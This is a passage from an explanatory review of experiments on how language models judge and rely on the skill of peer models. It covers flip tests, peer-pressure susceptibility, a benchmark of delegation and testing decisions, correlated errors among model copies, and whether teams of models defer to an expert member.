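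When the model saw the history and the new answers together, the same reward cut its coding score from 75.7% to 55.4%. Zhou's team suggests that the model learned to name a peer from clues in the new round, which defeats the purpose of the reward.

A later experiment used the method with four peers and newer models. In the harder setup, a single model wrote all the peers' arguments, defending the right answer for one peer and wrong answers for the other three. On 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, profiles raised Qwen 3-4B's accuracy from 70.0% to 85.6% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 84.4% to 96.7%, with answers only. On 40 GPQA questions, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% to 100%. The gains were smaller when the peers were four different models, none assigned a wrong answer to defend. The strong peer in that setup was Gemini 3 Flash, so the Gemini models had little to gain from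 it.

However, the models without profiles in these comparisons had no history either, so the gains could come from seeing the history or from summarising it first. A large model that saw the history and the new answers together, without a summary, might have done just as well. The evidence that models neglect a history unless they summarise it first therefore comes from the small models.

A second flip test shows how much the newer models relied on their profiles. The results are from MMLU-Pro with answers only, in the version where the model names a peer.

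| Model | Named the reliable peer | Accuracy, usual roles | Accuracy, flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 31.1 points |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 82.2% | 63.3% | 18.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 8.9 points |

GPT-5-mini almost always identified which peer to trust, but this seems to have determined only about 9% of its answers. When a peer has answered five out of five questions correctly, the ideal observer estimates that peer's accuracy at 6/7, or 86%, so a model should keep its own answer if it is more than 86% sure of it. But with the usual roles, GPT-5-mini got 11 of the 90 questions wrong and named the wrong peer on only one, so on at least ten questions it named the peer with the right answer and still answered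 wrongly. On those questions, it was either overconfident or didn't use its own profile.

A correct profile mattered more for a weaker model. On GPQA with answers only, Qwen 3-8B was right on 75.0% of the 16 questions for which it had named the reliable peer and on 33.3% of the other 24. The new questions should have been about equally hard in both groups, since Zhou's team drew the past questions at random, but the groups are small.

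Relying on a profile lowers accuracy when the trusted peer is wrong. With four wrong peers, Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA accuracy fell from 72.5% without a history to 35.0% with a profile identifying the most trustworthy peer. Accuracy recovered to 55.0% when the second step also included the model's own independent reasoning about the question.

### Testing a profile before relying on it

The model in this method never tests its profile before using it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does. A language model writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, goals or competence, such as that the player is highly skilled or negligent. It then predicts the player's behaviour from each hypothesis and updates the hypothesis's value V by

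V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one, and α is 0.3. When V reaches 0.7, the agent starts to base its plans on the hypothesis, and it stops when V falls below 0.7 again. If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.76, and one wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. The agent therefore needs consistent evidence to adopt a hypothesis and drops it quickly when the player's behaviour changes. It also sees its best earlier hypotheses when it writes new ones, so it can refine them.

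Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games, including a kitchen where players have to divide the work and a version of rock-paper-scissors. It beat other language-model agents in most scenarios of every game, and it beat agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of the four games. Removing parts of the system showed that testing and refining the hypotheses mattered to its success. This may help explain why writing down a guess about its opponent's beliefs did not reliably improve GPT-5.4's forecasts in the hide-and-seek experiments, since that step did not include testing the guess.

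The method needs feedback, and in the games, it gets this whenever the other player acts. In a quiz where answers aren't marked, a model could only test a hypothesis such as "George is good at science" against its own view of the right answers.

### Past agreement and peer pressure

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) also gives models a history of unmarked answers, but varies how often the peers agreed with the model. Its test, KAIROS, has 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters first answered alone. Each model then saw four past rounds with its own answers and its peers' answers, followed by the same question with answers from three to six peers. The peers had agreed with the model in anywhere from none to all four of the past rounds.

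The paper calls this share of agreement the peers' "trust level". Its 2026 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, calls it "rapport", which fits better because a peer can agree with a model's mistakes. Agreement is evidence of a peer's skill only if the model does better than guessing. Suppose the questions have four options, a good peer is right 90% of the time and a poor one 30%, and all mistakes are random. If the model is right 60% of the time, it is about 17 times as likely to agree with the good peer in all four rounds as with the poor one. If the model is only guessing, it is equally likely to agree with either.

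On the new question, the peers either repeated the model's original answer or opposed it. When the model had been right, opposing peers gave the wrong answer it found either most or least plausible. When the model had been wrong, they gave either another plausible wrong answer or the right one. For Qwen2.5-14B, past agreement changed the peers' influence.

| Model's original answer and what the peers say | Ends with the right answer, no past agreement | Ends with the right answer, full past agreement |
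|---|---|---|
| Right, peers repeat it | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right, peers give the most plausible wrong answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right, peers give the least plausible wrong answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong, peers give the right answer | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Wrong, peers repeat it | 9.2% | 2.9% |

Past agreement made the peers more influential in every row, so the model did use the history. But the new answers had a larger effect. Peers that had never agreed with the model still led it to abandon a right answer about three times in ten. Peers that had always agreed with it did so nearly half the time, and their implausible answers swayed it as often as their plausible ones.

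KAIROS sets the peers' current behaviour independently of their history, so the history doesn't help predict whether they are right this time. The results therefore show that the history influences the model, but not whether the model would use an informative history well. Of the three kinds of peer behaviour, two push a model that was right towards a mistake, while only one offers the right answer to a model that was wrong, so a model that is easily swayed in both directions will lose accuracy. Without extra training, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.7% relative to their accuracy when answering alone, equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 55%.

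### With and without an answer to judge

Almost all of Ackerman's models delegated more to better teammates, whereas the small models in the first flip test hardly used the history. The two results are compatible because Ackerman's models had ten times as many past results, all of them marked, and no new answer to judge instead. Most of those models were also much larger.

Models can still use a peer's history when they see its answer, since past agreement affected Qwen2.5-14B in KAIROS and profiles affected Gemini 3 Flash. Seeing the answer probably reduces the history's influence. The small models' results also suggest this, because the history had a small effect when the prompt showed only the peers' answers, and that effect disappeared when the prompt also included their reasoning.

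One could test this by varying the teammate's record in the Delegate Game from 5 to 45 right out of 50 and showing the teammate's answer on half of the new questions. The record should matter less when the answer is visible, because the model can partly check the answer. Once a separate test has measured how well the model can tell the teammate's right answers from its wrong ones, the odds formula gives how much less the record should matter. If the record's effect drops by more than that, the model is neglecting the record.

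## Relying on an imperfect partner when mistakes have costs

In the Delegate Game, every wrong answer counts the same, and the model can only answer or delegate. In other settings, a model can often spend resources to check its partner's work, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. Even a correct estimate of the partner's skill then isn't enough to decide whether to check. Suppose a partner is right 90% of the time, and the model can give up 1 point for a check that catches and fixes any mistake. If a mistake loses 5 points, relying on the partner without checking loses 0.5 points on average, so the model shouldn't check. If a mistake loses 50 points, the average loss is 5 points, so the model should check.

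When the model delegates a job, it also sees whether its partner can do it, which it wouldn't find out by doing the job itself. The result may help it decide who should do a more important job later.

### Working out the best choice

Chu and Huang, in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built a benchmark of 324 scenarios around such decisions. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a test or help a partner improve. The rules of each scenario are complete, so one can calculate the best choice by working backwards from the last decision. The expected total cost of taking action a after history h is

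Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o),

where c is the immediate cost and the sum runs over everything the model might observe next, o. V is the expected cost of the remaining decisions if the model makes the best choice each time. It equals the lowest Q available at that point, and is zero after the last decision.

In one scenario, a model can give a partner a small job in domain X, then a job in domain Y, then a large job in X. In each domain, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. A strong partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The model loses 4, 8 and 12 points for failures on the three jobs. It can instead give up 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5 points to use a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's state in X, which makes the partner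 equally likely to be strong or weak there.

If the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the chance that the partner is strong in X rises to 87.5%, and the software change then lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the last job would cost 3.18 points on average, less than the backup. If the partner fails the first job, delegating the last one would cost 5.88, so the model should pay 3.5 for the backup. The job in Y costs 2.24 on average in both cases. The partner's initial chance of success is 72%, which makes the average loss on the first job 1.12, so the expected total cost of delegating it is

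1.12 + 0.72 × (2.24 + 3.18) + 0.28 × (2.24 + 3.50) = 6.63.

Starting with the backup gives a total of 7.54. Delegating the first job instead saves 0.91 points, of which 0.68 come from that job itself and 0.23 from having seen the partner work.

The prompt gives the model all the starting probabilities and success rates, so the model only has to update stated odds after one or two results. The benchmark therefore mainly tests how a model uses an estimate. In the Delegate Game, by contrast, the model has to infer a teammate's skill from 50 marks.

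GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the seven models Chu and Huang tested, making the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The others ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3%. Some errors came from replies that the scoring program couldn't read, not from misjudging partners. Each unreadable reply ended the scenario, so Qwen never reached 98 of its 972 decisions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never reached 82.

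### Reacting to evidence and choosing well

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories. The model's earlier actions are the same in both histories in a pair, but the evidence about the partner or the process behind it differs. The best next choice changes in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. In the scenario above, for example, the result of the job in Y is not evidence of the partner's skill in X, so it should not affect who does the last job.

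| Model | Changed or kept its choice as it should | Made the best choice in both histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 | 29 |

Sonnet 5 reacted correctly to the evidence in every pair but made the best choice in both halves of only 86.1% of pairs. In one pair, the model has to pick a contract for a partner whose last job either passed or failed a quality check. After a pass, the default contract is best. After a failure, the best choice is a performance contract, which costs more but can get the partner to try harder. Sonnet 5 and Gemini chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after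 the failure, but they paid for too much protection both times.

A model that always changed its choice would react in the right way in 31 pairs, so this standard is fairly easy to meet. The Delegate Game's test for other-modelling is similarly easy to pass. Sonnet 5's shortfall here is only five pairs, but its errors in the full scenarios also often involve paying for protection or information it didn't need.

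### When a check is worth its price

Testing a partner is useful only if a possible result would change a later decision. Suppose a model should rely on a partner that is more than 70% likely to be right, and it currently estimates that likelihood at 90%. A failed test would lower the estimate to 80%, and a passed test would raise it to 92%. The model should rely on the partner either way, so the test has no value, even though it improves the estimate.

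In one of the benchmark's scenarios, an archive team can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The result would occasionally improve a later decision, saving 0.046 on average. Buying the test therefore raises the expected total cost by about 0.25, from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it, and Sol declined.

Models often pay to test a collaborator when they should not, though they lose little by it. Chu and Huang included 74 scenarios in which a model could test one of two collaborators before one of them might be replaced. Skipping the test was best in 32 of these. Of those 32, Sonnet 5 tested in 29, Gemini in 26 and Sol in none. The models bought 108 needless tests in total, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision.

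Of the 108 tests the models bought, 107 were on the collaborator who was going to stay. The models apparently accounted for the fact that information about someone who may leave soon loses its value, but they didn't weigh the value of the lasting information against its fee. Haiku 4.5 also skipped the test in eight of the 42 scenarios where one was worth buying, and Qwen skipped it in five.

### Learning about a partner from its work

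Delegating can be a less costly way to learn about a partner than testing. In another scenario, a model has to pick a shipping route and has two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both only reveals whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right. This information lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681, so the model should rely on one adviser despite the higher immediate cost.

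In 15 scenarios, the best first choice led to a larger immediate loss but was still best because of the information it would reveal. Sol made that choice in all 15 scenarios, Luna and Gemini each in 12, DeepSeek in nine and Qwen in three. Sonnet 5 made it once and Haiku 4.5 never did. Otherwise, both chose the option with the smallest immediate loss.

Seven of these scenarios have a matching version in which the model can buy an audit to learn about its partner. Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times, but in the ordinary versions it never chose the action that would have revealed similar information. It also bought many needless tests, so it seems to respond more to whether an option is presented as a check than to how useful the information would be.

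Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave models longer to learn. In each of 50 rounds, a model delegated an arithmetic question to one of two peers, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt listed each peer's results so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 often settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it for the rest of the run, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that favours less-tried peers outperformed the models and chose the better peer in most rounds.

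Sticking with the worse peer loses a model only five right answers in 50 on average. A model can also reason well and still end up with the worse peer, because even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would have the better record about one time in five. But a model that commits after a few questions has much less evidence, and it can't correct an unlucky start if it never goes back to the other peer. The Delegate Game avoids this problem by giving the model a record that doesn't depend on its own choices.

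### Supplying the exact probabilities

Models might make these mistakes because they estimate the partner wrongly or because they fail to work out what to do with a good estimate. To separate the two, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and, after every result, told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, but not the average cost of each action.

This made little difference overall. Across the seven models, 396 decisions had the same history and a readable answer in both runs. With the probabilities, 18 of these changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five. Qwen made three correct decisions in 20 of the scenarios instead of 12, but most of that gain came from giving more answers that the program could read. Only two of its corrections replaced a readable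 wrong answer.

The models had already made most of these decisions correctly, which left little room for improvement. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once with the probabilities and once without, so some of the changes in either direction may be random variation. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models' estimates were good enough and that the models had trouble using them. It does suggest that an accurate estimate of a partner isn't enough to prevent mistakes.

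### Paying to check a teammate over many games

In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), by contrast, models had to learn from experience how reliable a teammate was. Four agents are trapped in a room and can leave only if one of them volunteers a password made up of the answers to four puzzles. Each agent knows the answer to its own puzzle and can pay a coin to look at another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model being tested, and the fourth, D, follows a script.

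Chen tested models with and without a memory, which was a summary of past games carried into the next one. When D was always right, memory reduced checks per game from 4.9 to 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 2.8 to 0.4 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked far less with memory, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

These totals include checks on every teammate, so they reflect trust in the whole team, not just in D. Where a model directs its checks after a teammate fails better shows whether it keeps track of that teammate. When D was wrong in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its later checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7% without memory. Opus 4.6 aimed about a quarter of its checks at D with or without memory, and it checked the whole team more than when D had always been right.

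The timing of failures also mattered. After two failures in a row, Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% after two spread-out failures. An observer who only counts mistakes would treat the two records alike. An observer who gives recent games more weight would be more suspicious after the spread-out failures, because one of them happened later. Chen suggests that the models remember the past as a short story, in which two failures in a row look like a pattern.

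Chen did not calculate the best number of checks, so we can't tell whether 0.4 per game was too few. But checking too much clearly hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least in every scenario where D sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

If acting on a wrong belief about a teammate does harm, a model may do better to ignore its beliefs unless they are accurate enough. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate the minimum accuracy. Let 0 be the value of not acting on a belief, 1 the value of acting on a correct one, and l the value of acting on a wrong one. If the model's beliefs are right a fraction a of the time, acting on them is worth

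a + (1 − a)l

on average. If l is negative, this is zero when a(1 − l) = −l, so the break-even accuracy is

a\* = |l| / (1 + |l|).

If a wrong belief does as much harm as a correct one does good, l is −1 and the break-even accuracy is 50%. If it does three times as much harm, l is −3 and the break-even accuracy is 75%. A model that is right about its teammates 70% of the time should act on its beliefs in the first case but not in the second.

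Beaumaster and Schrater tested this in three simulated tasks, each with a different hidden trait to infer. In one, a coordinator assigns tasks to workers who follow hidden rules about which tasks suit them. In another, agents have to gather food together, and each has a hidden strength level, the only one of the three traits that is a skill. The third is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints. In the study's version, each player interprets hints by a hidden convention.

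Increasing the penalty for a wrong action raised the break-even accuracy in all three settings. It rose from 65.5% to 77.9% in task assignment, which corresponds to l falling from about −1.9 to −3.5, and from 32% to 64% in foraging. In Hanabi, where a team that loses all its lives scores zero, it was 62% with five lives and 85% with one.

The direction of an error in estimating skill also matters. A planner that underestimates a forager's skill sends too many agents to collect a piece of food, which wastes effort but never causes failure, whereas if it overestimates the forager, the group may fail and incur a penalty. The break-even accuracy for underestimates was therefore about 70% regardless of the penalty, while overestimates became the more harmful error once the penalty was large enough. When the penalty for failure is large, a planner that tends to underestimate its partners may do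 better than one that is more accurate but sometimes overestimates them.

Accuracy alone can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly identified only 50% of the workers' rules, well below the accuracy needed to break even if errors were randomly distributed. But acting on its guesses still helped at every level of harm tested, because only about 1% of its errors could lead to the harmful kind of assignment.

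### Errors that several observers share

A team might guard against misjudging someone by having several members judge that person separately. If each of three observers is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But if they always make the same errors, all three are wrong together 20% of the time, so the extra observers don't help.

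Beaumaster and Schrater measured this in Hanabi with five language models. Each model read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred which hint convention each player was using. The table shows the results for the least and most accurate models. It includes only players who had received a hint, because the transcripts contained no evidence about the other players.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
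|---|---|---|
| One observer misreads a teammate | 32% | 11% |
| All three would misread, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three copies do misread | 16% | 9% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it all misread a teammate a little more than half as often. Most of its remaining errors were on teammates that nearly every copy misread. When one copy misread a teammate, three others also did 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Suppose every copy misreads the same 9% of teammates and makes independent errors on about 3% of the rest. A single copy would then be wrong nearly 12% of the time, and all three would be wrong 9% of the time, close to the figures for Opus 5.5. By this measure, three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth only 1.11 independent observers.

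Opus 5.5 judged these players no more accurately at its highest effort setting, though it used 13 times as many tokens per answer. Mixing models helped somewhat. Members of teams drawn from four different Claude models were individually less accurate than copies of Opus 5.5, but all the observers on a mixed team misjudged a teammate at once 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for teams of copies.

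Whether shared errors hurt depends on the task. Suppose two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, independent errors cause failure 4% of the time and shared errors 20%. If it fails when either is wrong, shared errors still cause failure 20% of the time, but independent errors cause it 36% of the time. Hanabi is mostly the kind of task that fails only when both are wrong, as long as the team has lives to spare, because one player who reads a teammate correctly can often make up for another's mistake.

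The language models in these experiments inferred conventions and rules but did not estimate a teammate's skill. Still, shared errors seem likely in skill estimates too. If a mediocre teammate happened to get 30 of 50 questions right, every copy of a model that read this record would overestimate the teammate.

### Whether teams follow their most able member

Using a partner's skill is harder when several partners have to agree. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tested whether teams of four models could match their best member. In one task, taken from research on human groups, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. One member, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about the items. The models discussed the ranking for four rounds, then chose the team's answer by majority vote of their final answers. Some teams were also told who the expert was and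 instructed to start from the expert's complete ranking and change it only for a specific reason. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

The error is the total number of places the items are out of position, so lower is better. A second task was about survival at sea, and in a third, teams ranked four candidates in a student election.

| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, team not told | One expert, team told |
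|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself did little harm. Teams with one expert did much worse, and telling them which member was the expert brought a clear improvement only in the election task. The expert has one vote in four, so the team can match the expert's ranking only if other members adopt it. In the transcripts, the other members often proposed a compromise instead. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another member then suggested moving it up by less. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert tended to do better on two of the three tasks.

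A more forceful prompt that told members to copy the expert exactly reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert. Models can therefore defer when instructions rule out compromise. But deferring completely has risks, because compromise seems to protect teams from bad members. When one member tried to sabotage the ranking, the teams' results hardly suffered.

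The study also tested teams of stronger models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five sets, including Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and MATH-500 (maths problems). The expert varied by question. For each one, the researchers chose a model that had answered correctly and told the team that this model had the most expertise on the question, without saying that its answer was right.

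| Question set | Best member alone | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Measured against the last column, teams that were told who the expert was lost between 3.7% of the possible performance on SimpleQA and 24.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and they beat their best single member on four of the five sets. In the paper's summary, the loss is up to 41.1% even when teams know who the expert is, but that figure is for teams that were not told. The teams that were told had help that no real team would get, because the researchers needed the correct answers to decide whom to name.

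Without that help, teams came within two points of their best member on four sets and fell 10.5 points short on MATH-500. Two of the four models on the MATH-500 team got fewer than 40% of the problems right alone, so the best member had more weak votes to overcome. Teams whose members are about equally good have less expertise to lose. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used three small models of similar ability from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that discussion improved their joint judgement more than combining their separate answers did. This fits the Hanabi results, in which models that differed from each other shared fewer errors.

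An agent may not gain much even when it consults the right partner. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six copies of a model one passage each, and only two of the passages contained evidence needed to answer a question. An algorithm, not the models, chose whose answer each copy would read, based on how well copies had done after reading each peer's earlier answers. When the algorithm kept its records from 40 previous questions, copies of Qwen3-32B read the answer of another copy with evidence 4.9 percentage points more often, and copies of Gemma-4-31B 4.1 points more often. The scores of their final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points out of 100, respectively, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Such a small change in whom the copies consulted could not have raised their scores much, so the result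 doesn't show how well they used the answers they read.
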